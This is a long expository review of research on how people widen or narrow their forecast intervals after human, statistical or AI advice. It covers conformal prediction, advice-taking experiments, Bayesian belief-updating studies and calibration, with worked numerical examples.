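Conformal prediction can correct an AI system's intervals without changing the system. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, which needs only a set of past estimates and the true values.

Suppose the oil analyst's company has kept 99 of the AI system's past forecasts. It calculates how far each one was from the eventual price, sorts these errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th, which is $14. If the system's new estimate is $78, the 90% interval is $64 to $92. In general, with n past forecasts, the company takes the error at this position in the sorted list:

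position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a 90% interval, α is again 0.10.

The new interval is mathematically guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of containing the truth, and with 99 past forecasts and no tied errors, the chance is at most 91%. The guarantee requires only that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have come in any order. It holds however the AI system works and whether or not its errors follow a bell curve. In the weather study, conformal prediction brought hit rates very close to their targets for forecasts from 1 to 15 days ahead, with almost no loss on a score that accounts for both accuracy and width.

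However, the guarantee applies to the average over similar cases, so it is of little help in judging any particular one. If one quarter in five is turbulent, the company's intervals could contain the oil price 97.5% of the time in calm quarters and 60% in turbulent ones, for an average of 90%. The basic method also gives every forecast an interval of the same width, so the analyst cannot tell from the interval which kind of quarter to expect. More elaborate versions vary the width from case to case.

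The average is also taken over different possible sets of past cases, but a company has only one set. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) estimated that, for sets of possible answers to multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%, the hit rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, depending on which set of past cases was used.

Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption for many forecasts. If the company collected its 99 errors in peacetime and a war then disrupts oil supplies, the intervals may be far too narrow. They may also be too narrow if the errors came from routine forecasts and the analyst consults the system only about unusually difficult ones.

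The guarantee also does not ensure that intervals are narrow enough to be useful. Sheng and colleagues applied conformal prediction to language models' ratings of written reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. One method reached a hit rate of 95% on a set of commonsense questions, but its intervals covered an average of 3.53 points of the scale's 4-point range. Another method gave narrower intervals, but its hit rates were 69% to 79% on four datasets of around 200 examples each, below the 90% target.

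Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the AI system's interval. If the analyst moves a bound or averages the interval with their own, the new range has to be tested separately.

### Showing language models the human forecast

In an early study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual advice experiment by having AI systems receive the advice. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 a set of 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024. Each model gave a range of probabilities, received the human participants' median forecast, and gave a new range. The researchers repeated this three times per question.

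When the human median lay inside a model's first range, the model usually narrowed that range. GPT-4's average range shrank from 17.75 to 14.22 percentage points, and Claude 2's from 11.67 to 8.28. Both models also moved their forecasts further when the human median was further away, and both became more accurate. But averaging each model's first forecast with the human median would have been more accurate still.

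Schoenegger and colleagues regard the narrowing as appropriate, but the experiment gives only weak support for this. The prompt stated that single forecasters find it hard to beat a crowd, which may have led the models to treat agreement as a reason for confidence. No comparison group of models answered twice without seeing the median, so some of the narrowing might have happened anyway. The ranges also can't be checked by hit rate, because an event given a 60% to 75% chance either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome shows whether the range was too narrow.

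## Experiments in which people redraw their intervals after advice

The most direct evidence on how people redraw their intervals comes from a stock-forecasting study that predates today's AI systems. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal and colleagues (2009) asked 76 students to forecast the prices of 30 stocks. For each stock, students gave a best estimate, a 70% interval and a 95% interval. They then saw an advisor's estimate and intervals for the same stock and could change any of their own numbers.

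All the students saw the same advice, which a person had produced, but one group believed it came from a human expert and the other believed it came from a statistical forecasting method. The second group was still in a similar position to the oil analyst, since these students had given their own ranges and then saw ranges they thought came from a machine.

Students who thought they were hearing from an expert moved their bounds 40% to 46% of the way towards the advice. Those who thought it came from a model moved 29% to 34%. Hit rates rose in both groups:

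| Interval and label on the advice | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Extra width needed before | Extra width needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, expert | 51% | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| 70%, model | 57% | 63% | 31% | 16% |
| 95%, expert | 76% | 87% | 67% | 29% |
| 95%, model | 81% | 88% | 50% | 26% |

The last two columns show how much the students would have had to widen their intervals to reach the nominal level, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Both groups were still overprecise after the advice, but by roughly half as much as before.

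The label clearly affected how far students moved, but there is little sign that it affected how well calibrated they became. Hit rates rose more in the expert-label group, by 9 percentage points on 70% intervals and 11 on 95% intervals, against 6 and 7 in the model-label group. But the expert-label group started further below the target and had more room to improve. As a share of the initial shortfall, the gains were almost identical on 70% intervals (47% with the expert label and 46% with the model label) and fairly close on 95% intervals (58% and 50%). The model-label group also finished with slightly higher hit rates.

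### Wider ranges or better centres

Hit rates can rise because intervals become wider or because they move closer to the true value. Önkal and colleagues report hit rates but not widths, so their results do not show whether the intervals widened. Better centring explains at least part of the improvement, because the students' best estimates became more accurate in both groups.

If errors follow a bell curve, the expert-label students could have raised the hit rate of their 70% intervals from 51% to 60% by making them 22% wider around the same centres. Keeping the widths the same and cutting their typical error by 18% would have had the same effect. Other combinations would also fit, including narrower intervals with much smaller errors.

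The narrower option is worth checking, because it is what a textbook calculation would recommend to a student who trusted both sets of intervals. If both widths are accurate and the errors are independent, someone who moves the correct fraction w towards the advice should also narrow their interval:

new width = own width × √(1 − w)

Under the formula, a student who moved 43% of the way, about the average under the expert label, would have made the interval a quarter narrower. For the hit rate to still rise to 60%, the student's typical error would have needed to fall by 38%. That would require an advisor whose errors were independent of the students' and little more than half as large. Such an advisor is hard to imagine for share prices, because much of the error comes from news nobody could have foreseen. The students probably narrowed their intervals by less than the formula recommends,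 and they may have widened them.

There is also a hint that the students widened their 95% intervals. If they had only improved their centres, the ratio of width to typical error would have risen equally for the 70% and 95% intervals. By the bell-curve calculation, it rose 22% for the 70% intervals and 29% for the 95% intervals under the expert label, and 14% and 19% under the model label. The 95% intervals may therefore have become wider relative to the 70% ones. This evidence is weak because share prices make large jumps more often than a bell curve allows, which could distort the comparison.

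The figures for how far the bounds moved do not help much either. Moving both bounds by the same fraction of the way to the advice always gives a width between the person's own and the advisor's, but the published fractions are averages over many stocks, and an average can hide very different revisions. Suppose the person from the running example, whose interval is 84 to 116, receives advice of 104 to 136 on one question and 64 to 96 on another. If they become more certain both times, they might answer 98 to 122 and then 78 to 102. The lower bound moves 70% of the way to the advice on the first question and 30% on the second, while the upper bound moves 30% and then 70%, so both average 50%. If they become less certain both times, they might answer 87 to 133 and then 67 to 113. Both bounds again average 50%, although these intervals are nearly twice as wide as the first pair.

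A researcher could tell the two people apart by reporting interval widths. Sorting the questions by whether the advice was above or below the person's estimate would also work, because a person who is narrowing their interval moves the bound that is farther from the advice by the larger fraction.

Two features of the design also make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the advice. Both groups received advice, so no group answered twice without it. Some people may widen a range on a second look because they have had time to think of what could go wrong. Although the 76 students gave more than 2,000 revised intervals at each level, these covered only 30 stocks and a single set of advice. If a few of the stocks happened to move towards the advisor's forecasts, hit rates would have risen in both groups.

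### When the statistical advice is overprecise

In their second study, Önkal and colleagues gave each participant advice from two sources. When both sources carried the same label, statistical advice had as much influence as expert advice. When one was labelled an expert and the other a statistical method, participants paid much more attention to the expert. People may therefore be fairly willing to use a model's forecast when it is all they have, but set it aside once a human opinion is available, as when an analyst reads an AI system's range alongside a colleague's.

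Setting the statistical advice aside may have helped calibration here. Its 70% intervals contained the eventual price 23% of the time, and its 95% intervals 60% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the 70% intervals needed to be about three and a half times as wide to match their stated rates, and the 95% intervals more than twice as wide. The students in the first study had done better than this before they received any advice.

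Suppose a student's 95% intervals have a hit rate of 80%, and the student moves each bound 40% of the way towards advice like this. If the student and the advisor make errors of the same size and the move does not reduce the student's errors, the hit rate falls to about 73%. More accurate centres could offset this drop. The student cannot tell from the label whether that will happen, and would need the method's record on similar stocks.

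Students in 2009 may also have thought less of statistical methods than people now think of AI. They moved less than 35% of the way towards the supposed model's advice. People moved further towards AI advice in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

### Advice that agrees

Önkal's students became better calibrated after advice, but advice can also make overprecision worse. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) studied how people revise the probabilities they assign to all the possible answers, so they could detect a change in confidence even when the best guess did not change.

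They call their measure the influence of advice. Unlike the weight of advice, it can detect a response even when the advice matches the person's best estimate. For example, an AI system might agree with the oil analyst's best estimate, and the analyst might then move 10 percentage points of probability from the outermost prices to the middle ones.

In several experiments, Soll and colleagues varied the advisor's quality and measured how closely the advice agreed with each person's first opinion. When a high-quality advisor largely agreed, people hardly changed their best guess, so their accuracy hardly changed either, but their confidence rose significantly. Soll and colleagues conclude that people take more advice than the usual measure suggests, and that this can be harmful because most people are already overconfident and agreement can make them more so.

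This may seem odd, since agreement from a good advisor is real evidence, but an overprecise person starts from an interval that is already too narrow. Suppose the person in the running example gives 84 to 116, as if their errors had a standard deviation of 10, when the true figure is 20. An advisor then gives exactly the same interval. The person takes both widths at face value, treats the two opinions as independent, and narrows to 88 to 112. The effect on the hit rate depends on the advisor:

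| The advisor who agrees | Hit rate of 84–116 | Hit rate of 88–112 | Correct 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, standard deviation 10 | 93% | 82% | 85–115 |
| Independent errors, standard deviation 20 | 74% | 60% | 77–123 |
| Same errors as the person | 58% | 45% | 67–133 |

These hit rates cover only the questions on which the person and the advisor agree. In the first row, the person's original interval does very well on those questions, although it contains the truth only 58% of the time overall. An answer is probably good when an accurate and independent advisor also gives it, so the person could leave the interval almost unchanged and be well calibrated. By narrowing it, they treat the agreement as a reason to be more certain when they had already been too certain before the advice.

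In the other two rows, the person should widen the interval even though the advisor agrees completely, because the first interval was too narrow. Someone who started with the correct interval, 67 to 133, could narrow it after an independent advisor agreed and still have a much wider range than 84 to 116. This result is uncomfortable for designers of AI forecasting tools, because few people would see agreement as a reason for more doubt.

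Advisor quality therefore has two opposing effects on calibration. Agreement from a better advisor justifies more certainty, so narrowing an interval by the same amount causes less overconfidence. But people are also likely to narrow their intervals more when they think highly of the advisor. Whether a good advisor improves or worsens their calibration depends on which effect is larger. Consistent with this, Soll and colleagues found that heeding advice reduced overconfidence in some circumstances and increased it in others.

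### Why the two studies can both be right

Önkal's students became less overprecise after advice, while people in Soll and colleagues' experiments could become more overprecise. The most likely explanation is that the studies differed in how far the advice was from people's first answers.

The overprecise person with the interval 84 to 116 might instead receive a conflicting interval of 104 to 136 from the accurate advisor, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. Given both estimates, the most likely value is 116, the upper bound of the person's interval, so that interval has only a 50% chance of containing the truth. If the person moves both bounds 40% of the way towards the advice, roughly as Önkal's students did, the new interval is 92 to 124. It is as wide as the original but has an 81% chance of containing the truth.

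So the same person, with the same advisor, loses hits by reacting to agreement and gains many more by reacting to disagreement. If half the questions were of each kind, the overall hit rate would rise from 71% to 82%. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure would report better calibration and miss the decline on questions where the advisor agreed. The improvement would not come from admitting more uncertainty, because the person's intervals would be narrower on average.

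Distance could reconcile the two studies if Önkal's students often saw forecasts some way from their own. The students' hit rates combine all 30 stocks, so the rates do not show what happened when the advice was close. If Soll and colleagues are right, the students should have narrowed their intervals when it was. Anyone with the original data could check this by sorting the revisions by how far the advice was from the student's own forecast. The two studies also differ in other ways, such as the quality of the advice, so distance may not be the whole explanation.

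In experiments by Schultze and colleagues, confidence ratings rose most after the closest advice, which suggests that the distance between the advice and a person's own estimate matters. Participants gave low weight to very distant advice and also to very near advice, because people who saw a number close to their own often did not bother to change it. Schultze and colleagues thus corrected earlier reports that people give advice less weight the farther it lies from their own answer. In absolute terms, participants moved their estimates farther as the distance increased.

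Schultze and colleagues suggest that people give little weight to near advice because any answer within some region around their own estimate seems practically the same to them. They expect this region to differ between people and, for the same person, between questions. Advice inside it would leave the centre of a person's interval where it was and make them surer of it. Forecasters may regard anything inside their own interval as agreement. If so, a forecaster with a very wide interval would find support in almost any advice, while an overprecise one would find conflict more often, which might prompt a second look.

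Advice can also agree with a person's estimate for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Schultze and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yaniv, Shoham Choshen-Hillel and Maxim Milyavsky in which people saw the estimates of three advisors. The experimenters either drew the advisors at random or picked those whose estimates were closest to the person's own. The selected advisors were less informative because they had been chosen for agreeing, but people who saw their estimates were much more likely to keep their first answer. Someone who narrowed an interval after such advice would resemble the case in the last row of the table above.

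### Choosing a wider or narrower marker

Jaquiery tested advisors of this agreeable kind in an experiment that let people change the width of their range. In *Advice-taking in the Dates task*, an appendix to an Oxford doctoral thesis, participants dated twentieth-century events by dragging a marker onto a timeline. They chose a marker covering 1, 3 or 9 years, which earned 27, 9 or 3 points respectively if it included the correct year. After seeing an advisor's marker, which was always 7 years wide, they could move their own or swap it for one of a different width.

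Each participant received advice from two computer-generated advisors, on 14 questions each. One advisor usually placed its marker near the correct year and the other near the participant's own first answer, both with a standard deviation of 5 years. On about a fifth of the questions, both advisors instead gave advice that was neither correct nor close to the participant's answer. Jaquiery used these questions to compare their influence, because both advisors gave the same kind of advice on them.

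The analysis covers 29 people. Their average error fell by 9.3 years after advice from the accurate advisor and by 1.1 years after advice from the agreeing one, which mostly repeated their own answers. Participants who were told the correct answer after each question learned to tell the advisors apart, moving 67% of the way towards the accurate advisor and 29% towards the agreeing one. Those who received no such feedback gave the two advisors about equal weight, moving 60% and 65% of the way, a difference well within the margin of error. With about 15 people in each condition, these figures are rough, but the contrast between conditions is large.

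Professional forecasters may wait months to learn an outcome, so their situation is often closer to that of the group without feedback, and they could take a long time to notice that an AI system was echoing their drafts.

The results for marker width are less informative. At each width, people's errors were smaller after advice than before. People who chose wider markers made larger errors both times, so the choice of marker gave some indication of a person's likely error. But Jaquiery does not report how often people switched to a narrower or wider marker, so it is unclear whether the agreeing advisor made them more certain. The data are public, and the switches would be easy to count.

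Even that count would be hard to interpret because of how the markers are scored. *General method*, the thesis's chapter on its procedures, treats choosing a narrow marker as an implicit sign of confidence, but a participant who wants the highest average score should always choose the 1-year marker. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an event happened in 1944, and a 15% chance for each of 1943 and 1945. The 1-year marker on 1944 earns 27 × 0.2 = 5.4 points on average, while the 3-year marker covering 1943 to 1945 earns 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Whatever the participant believes, the 3-year marker can never earn more on average, because it covers at most three times the probability of the likeliest year and earns a third as many points when correct. The same reasoning applies to the 9-year marker.

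People who chose wide markers were therefore giving up points on average for a better chance of scoring something. They could have done so out of caution or uncertainty, and advice might affect either. Paying participants by the interval score would avoid this problem.

The widest marker was also too narrow to show how unsure people usually were. It covered 9 years, 4 on either side of its centre, but the average error before advice was more than 16 years. Someone who could place an event only within a few decades could not show this, and someone already using the widest marker could not widen it when an advisor disagreed. The task can therefore record a gain in certainty much more easily than a loss.

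### Intervals from AI systems

No published experiment seems to have collected people's intervals both before and after they saw an interval from an AI system. One may exist in medicine or in expert elicitation, where panels of specialists give ranges for uncertain quantities and often revise them after seeing one another's answers. In the closest recent experiments with AI advice, participants gave a single number rather than an interval.

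In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process"), participants used a slider to give a probability, saw an AI recommendation, and could then move the slider again. Those who took longer after the recommendation moved the slider further, although this may only be because moving a slider takes time. Some participants started with an extreme probability on the correct side, received a recommendation that confirmed it, and left the slider alone. They still spent a median of 2 seconds on the decision, which the study treats as a sign that they were not just avoiding the effort of moving the slider.

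Two seconds is not much time for reflection, but these participants resemble people whose best guess does not change after advice that agrees with it, and they may well have become more confident. A slider already near 0% or 100% has little room to show this, whereas a person who gives an interval for a price or a quantity can always narrow it.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* recorded people's forecasts before and after AI advice, as well as their stated confidence. Its model estimates how precise people think an AI system is from how far they move towards its forecast. With a single advisor, someone who moves 65% of the way would consider the AI's forecast about 1.9 times as precise as their own, where precision is one divided by the variance. By the formula given earlier, they should then also narrow their interval to 59% of its original width.

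People may not combine forecasts by the assumed rule. Someone can adopt most of an AI system's estimate out of deference and remain as unsure as before, or become less sure after seeing how far off their first answer seemed to be. *Strategic Advice* therefore treats the inferred precision as valid only if people do follow the rule. It also has no condition without advice, so a smaller error in the second forecast may not be due to the AI.

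The best model for a method that could separate these possibilities is an economic survey about human forecasters. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues told some randomly chosen households how uncertain professional forecasts of economic growth were, and told others both the average forecast and the uncertainty. The households gave distributions for future growth, from which the researchers calculated a mean and a variance.

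According to a summary on VoxEU, the treatments had different effects on the mean and the variance, and the researchers used these differences to study how uncertainty affects spending. An experimenter could similarly separate the effects of an AI system's estimate and its stated uncertainty by showing some forecasters only the estimate, some only the width of the interval, and some both. If forecasters who saw only the estimate narrowed their own ranges as much as those who saw both, the AI's stated uncertainty would be having little effect.

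## Experiments that compare revised beliefs with Bayes' rule

A hit rate measures a person's final interval, which depends on both their initial belief and how they revised it. Researchers can assess the revision separately using Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after seeing new evidence, based on their earlier belief and the strength of that evidence. They can ask a person how likely each possible value is, show them evidence of known strength, and ask again. They can then compare the second answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from that person's first answer.

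The calculation is easy for a percentage. Suppose a person is estimating what share of women in the tech industry often feel that mental health affects their work. They guess about 30%, and are roughly as unsure as if they had spoken to 20 such women, 6 of whom said yes. Their 90% interval is 15% to 48%. A survey of 158 women then finds 27 who say yes and 131 who say no. Bayes' rule adds the counts:

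new "yes" count = 6 + 27 = 33

new "no" count = 14 + 131 = 145

The new belief centres on about 19%, with a 90% interval of 14% to 24%.

### Survey results

Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, showed people a chart of a real survey and compared their revised beliefs with Bayes' rule. In the first study, 50 people gave the percentage they thought most likely and the probability that the true percentage was within a quarter of that value, both before and after seeing the chart. Only two people (4%) revised their most likely value to one very close to what Bayes' rule gave from their first answer. Another 44% ended too close to the survey result, 34% stayed too close to their first answer, and 18% moved away from the survey result.

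Kim and colleagues measured the gap between actual and correct beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 3.31 for individuals, the same as for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. When they averaged the counts across everyone and treated the group as one person, the divergence was only 0.11, which corresponds to centres about half a standard deviation apart.

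The group's good result doesn't reflect how most people behaved. Subtracting someone's first counts from their second gives the sample size they acted as if they had seen. In the second study, which had 400 people for each of two surveys, this perceived size averaged 212 for the survey of 158, but the median was 41. Averaging the counts across people in effect uses the mean of 212, which is fairly close to 158. The group can therefore look roughly Bayesian because a minority became far too certain, while at least half treated the survey as about a quarter of its real size or less. In the example above, someone who treated the survey as about a quarter of its real size would give a 90% interval of 13% to 30%.

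The second survey covered dementia among 750,000 residents of assisted living centres. A sample that large gives a correct 90% interval less than 0.2 percentage points wide. But the median perceived sample size was 52, hardly more than for the small survey, and even the group average was far too uncertain. When Kim and colleagues swapped the sample sizes of the two surveys, participants were again too uncertain about the larger sample, so the topic was not the cause.

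Some of this excess may come from how people had to answer. In one method, they placed 100 balls in bins five percentage points wide, so they could not express an interval of 0.2 points. In two other methods, they gave five plausible values. Kim and colleagues recorded anyone who gave the same value five times as knowing nothing, although that person may have been nearly certain. But over 85% of people using these two methods gave valid distributions, so these cases cannot explain the whole result.

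A third study tested an animated chart that flickered between results that other samples of the same size might have produced. The chart brought people reliably closer to Bayes' rule, though this improvement was about a tenth as large as the deviation caused by the huge sample. The median perceived sample size rose from 97 to 166 for the survey of 158, and from 216 to 734 for the survey of 750,000. The starting figures are higher than in the second study partly because Kim and colleagues substituted an average first answer for the half of participants who had not given one.

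### A line and a cone

In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (Karduni, Markant and colleagues, 2020), people rotated a line to show the relationship they thought most likely between two quantities, such as income tax rates and poverty rates. They then adjusted a cone around the line to cover the "plausible alternatives". The cone is an interval for the correlation, which can run from −1 to 1. After seeing a scatterplot, they drew the line and cone again.

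In the study's second experiment, 212 people saw scatterplots of 100-point samples. Some scatterplots came with a line showing the best estimate of the correlation, some with a line and a cone showing its 95% interval, and some with an animation of possible lines. People narrowed their own intervals by 0.10 more when they saw the cone than when they saw a plain scatterplot. The line alone and the animation made no clear difference.

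People also narrowed their cones by 0.29 more when the correlation was strong (0.9 in either direction) than when it was zero. Some extra narrowing is correct, because a 95% interval from 100 points is about 0.39 wide when the correlation is zero and only 0.08 wide when it is 0.9.

In the third experiment, with 267 people, Karduni and colleagues generated the data based on each person's first answer. The true correlation was either 0.25 or 1.0 away from the person's best guess, and the sample had 10 or 100 points. People revised their guesses more when the data contradicted them more strongly. For every 0.10 of extra distance, they moved about 0.073 further when they saw only a line, and less when the display also showed uncertainty (0.061 with a cone and 0.062 with the animation).

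The weaker response was probably an improvement. In most conditions, the model that best predicted people's new beliefs ignored their first ones, which suggests that people gave the data too much weight. When the data contradicted their first beliefs, a model that used those beliefs fit equally well only with the cone.

Contradiction had no detectable effect on the width of people's cones. This is reasonable for someone who trusts the sample, because in the earlier bell-curve calculation the distance between two estimates changes the centre but not the width. Sample size did affect width, especially when people could see the uncertainty. For every 0.10 increase in the width of the sample's 95% interval, people's cones changed by 0.013 in the wider direction with a line, 0.033 with a cone and 0.026 with the animation.

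As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, people remained more uncertain than Bayes' rule prescribes. The size of the difference is unclear because "plausible alternatives" doesn't specify a confidence level. A cone that is too wide for 95% could be right for someone who wanted to cover 99%. People who saw a cone may also have partly copied it, since they answered by drawing the same shape.

### AI recommendations

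*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the slider experiment described earlier, applies the design to AI advice. Its 377 participants gave the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, before and after receiving an AI system's prediction of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". The system was right 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the participants' first answers and 66% for their final ones.

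The system's recommendation was "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. That recommendation is therefore 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone who is not, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75. If someone's initial estimate is 45%, the odds are 0.82 to 1, and they become 2.25 to 1, or 69%, after an "Over 21" recommendation.

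| First answer | Bayes' rule after "Over 21" | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or lower (average 2.5%) | 7% at most, on average | Rose to 32% |
| About 45% | 69% | Rose by about 8 points |
| About 70% | 87% | No clear change |

When the AI system contradicted a nearly certain answer, people changed it far more than Bayes' rule implies, from 2.5% to 32%. In other cases they changed their answers too little, and overall they left 79% unchanged. Because a probability for a yes-or-no question expresses both a best guess and a degree of certainty, the move to 32% meant people were much less sure. They did not become noticeably surer when the AI system agreed with them.

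A standard way to summarise such data is to estimate how much weight people give each source when they combine the odds. Under Bayes' rule, both weights are 1. Here they were 0.51 for the AI system and 0.78 for the person's own first answer. But this formula captured only 42% of the variation that a model could have predicted. A simpler rule captured 91%. Under that rule, people keep their answer if it is already on the AI system's side of 50%, and otherwise move it 56% of the way to 50%.

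A more flexible version of this rule, fitted to each person separately, gave the AI system an average weight of 0.34. The weight was about 0.03 higher for every 10 percentage points of accuracy a person credited to the system, and about 0.03 lower for every 10 points of confidence in their own first answers. People gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Telling half the participants how often the system was right for each age group barely changed how they revised.

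Confidence in one's own answers is a good reason to discount advice only if the confidence is justified. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with 732 people and the same kind of photographs. Their AI system gave a calibrated percentage instead of a verdict. They measured each person's ability and calibration on photographs without AI help. People were calibrated if their average confidence matched their share of correct answers, and about 80% were overconfident.

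The AI system raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. Among equally calibrated people, those whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less. The largest gain, nearly 10 points, went to people who had low ability and knew it. More confident people lost out mainly on photographs that the system got right, while less confident people lost out mainly on those it got wrong.

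Less able people also tended to be worse calibrated, which limited how much AI help could narrow the performance gap. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted accuracy shrank by 34% with AI help. Caplin and colleagues calculate that it would have shrunk by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, although no one received calibration training.

Caplin and colleagues could not compare individual revisions with Bayes' rule because they had no first answers for the photographs with AI help. Their result still fits the earlier calculation in which an overprecise person should move 80% of the way to an accurate AI system's estimate, even though the person's stated interval justifies moving only halfway.

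### Why people seem both too unsure and too sure

Kim's and Karduni's participants narrowed their intervals less than they should have under Bayes' rule, while Soll and colleagues found that agreement from a good advisor could make people overconfident. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a Bayesian revision starts from the person's first interval. If that interval is too narrow, following Bayes' rule exactly can make calibration worse.

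In the earlier example, an overprecise person and an equally overprecise, independent advisor both give the interval 84 to 116. Applying Bayes' rule to the stated intervals gives 88 to 112. A person who narrows only half as much, to 86 to 114, has reacted too little by this standard. But the person's hit rate on questions where the two agree still falls from 74% to 68%, so the same revision counts as a step towards overconfidence in studies that measure hit rates.

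This cannot explain the result for 750,000 residents, because a sample that large makes the first belief almost irrelevant. The benchmark treats the survey as a random sample that measures the right thing. If the survey was sound in this way, those participants were too unsure, but they may have doubted that it was. Kim and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted the data source, but suggest that future studies could.

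Even a little distrust could have a large effect. Suppose a person thinks the survey's percentage may be biased by an amount with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the true share is around 17%, a survey of 158 then provides as much information as about 42 unbiased responses, and one of 750,000 as much as about 56. The median perceived sizes were 41 and 52. The close match is partly luck because the dementia survey concerned a different percentage, but the calculation shows that people can nearly ignore sample size without being irrational. Distrust is probably not the only cause, though, since the animated chart contained no information about bias and still raised the perceived size of the larger survey considerably.

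Distrust also explains only part of the weak reaction to AI advice. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* thought the system was right about 68% of the time, below the true 76%. Given that belief, someone at 45% should have moved up by about 18 points after seeing "Over 21", compared with 24 points under the true rates. Participants actually moved up by 8. They may have been slow to learn how good the system was. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people watch a simulated AI system succeed and fail at grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. People's beliefs about its accuracy moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. People also carried these beliefs over to the next task, where the system's accuracy was different.

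The strength of the evidence could also matter. If people treat almost any sample as if it had about 50 responses, they will narrow their intervals too little after a survey of thousands and too much after a survey of ten. The same habit could make them overconfident after advice, since one advisor's opinion is often fairly weak evidence. The photograph experiment does not fit this account well, because an AI verdict is also fairly weak evidence, yet its agreement had almost no effect. Perhaps "more likely over 21" seems to add nothing for someone who already thinks so, while it is more striking when an advisor independently gives the same number.

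An opinion also differs from a random sample because it may rest on information the person already has. The simple form of Bayes' rule assumes that the evidence is independent of that information once the true answer is fixed. In the photograph experiment, the person and the AI system judged the same face. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 56% of the photographs, but they agreed on 62.5%. Agreement was therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the table above implies. If a researcher sets no limit on the degree of dependence, Bayes' rule can justify almost any revision, unless the person's initial answer was exactly 0% or 100%.

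Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the dependence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* and had some of them assess the same chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities. The assessments made without AI let the researchers estimate how much the system's prediction added to what a radiologist already knew. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, they gave the AI predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading. AI help did not improve their average performance, although the system was more accurate than 78% of them.

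Together, these two mistakes can make someone move too little and still become too certain. In the earlier example, the person's interval was 84 to 116 and the AI system's was 104 to 136. If both widths are accurate but the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correct new interval is 94 to 126, which is hardly narrower than either. A person who gives the AI system half the weight it deserves, but treats its errors as independent of their own, gives 93 to 120. They have moved a third of the way to the AI system's estimate instead of halfway, and their 90% interval now has a hit rate of 83%. Persuading this person to trust the AI system more would improve the centre of the interval but make it even narrower, unless they also learned how much of the system's information they already had.

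## Whether people respond to the width of the interval they are shown

An AI system's estimate deserves more weight when its interval is narrow than when it is wide, as long as the widths are honest. If the person's errors and the system's errors are independent, the correct weight is:

weight on the AI's estimate = own variance / (own variance + AI's variance)

In the running example, the person's 90% interval is 84 to 116, centred on 100, and the AI's estimate is 120. The width of the AI's interval varies across the table. "Typical error" means the standard deviation of the error in the person's final estimate, which would be 10 without advice.

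| AI's 90% interval | Correct weight on the AI | Correct new 90% interval | Typical error with the correct weight | Typical error after always moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112–128 | 0.8 | 109–123 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 104–136 | 0.5 | 98–122 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 87–153 | 0.2 | 89–119 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Someone who ignores the width and always moves halfway loses some accuracy when the AI's interval is narrow. When the interval is wide, they do worse than if they had never seen the advice. Their calibration also suffers, because if they give 98 to 122 as their 90% interval every time, it contains the truth about 96% of the time in the top row and 70% in the bottom row.

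A forecaster who ignores the width of an AI's interval is probably discarding useful information, because all the language models in *QuantSightBench* gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off.

### Adding an interval to the advice

The largest set of experiments compares advice with an interval to advice without one. Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* (2023), ran 12 studies with 17,615 people. Participants, who earned bonuses for accuracy, predicted a number, such as the total points in an upcoming football game, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human advisor. Some also saw an interval, for example a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points around a best guess of 45. In ten studies they then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, and in the other two they typed a revised number,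 but participants never gave an interval of their own.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was usually small. In the largest study, 3,842 football fans chose the model's prediction 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without one. People predicting deaths from COVID-19 moved 52% of the way towards a model's forecast with an interval and 48% without one.

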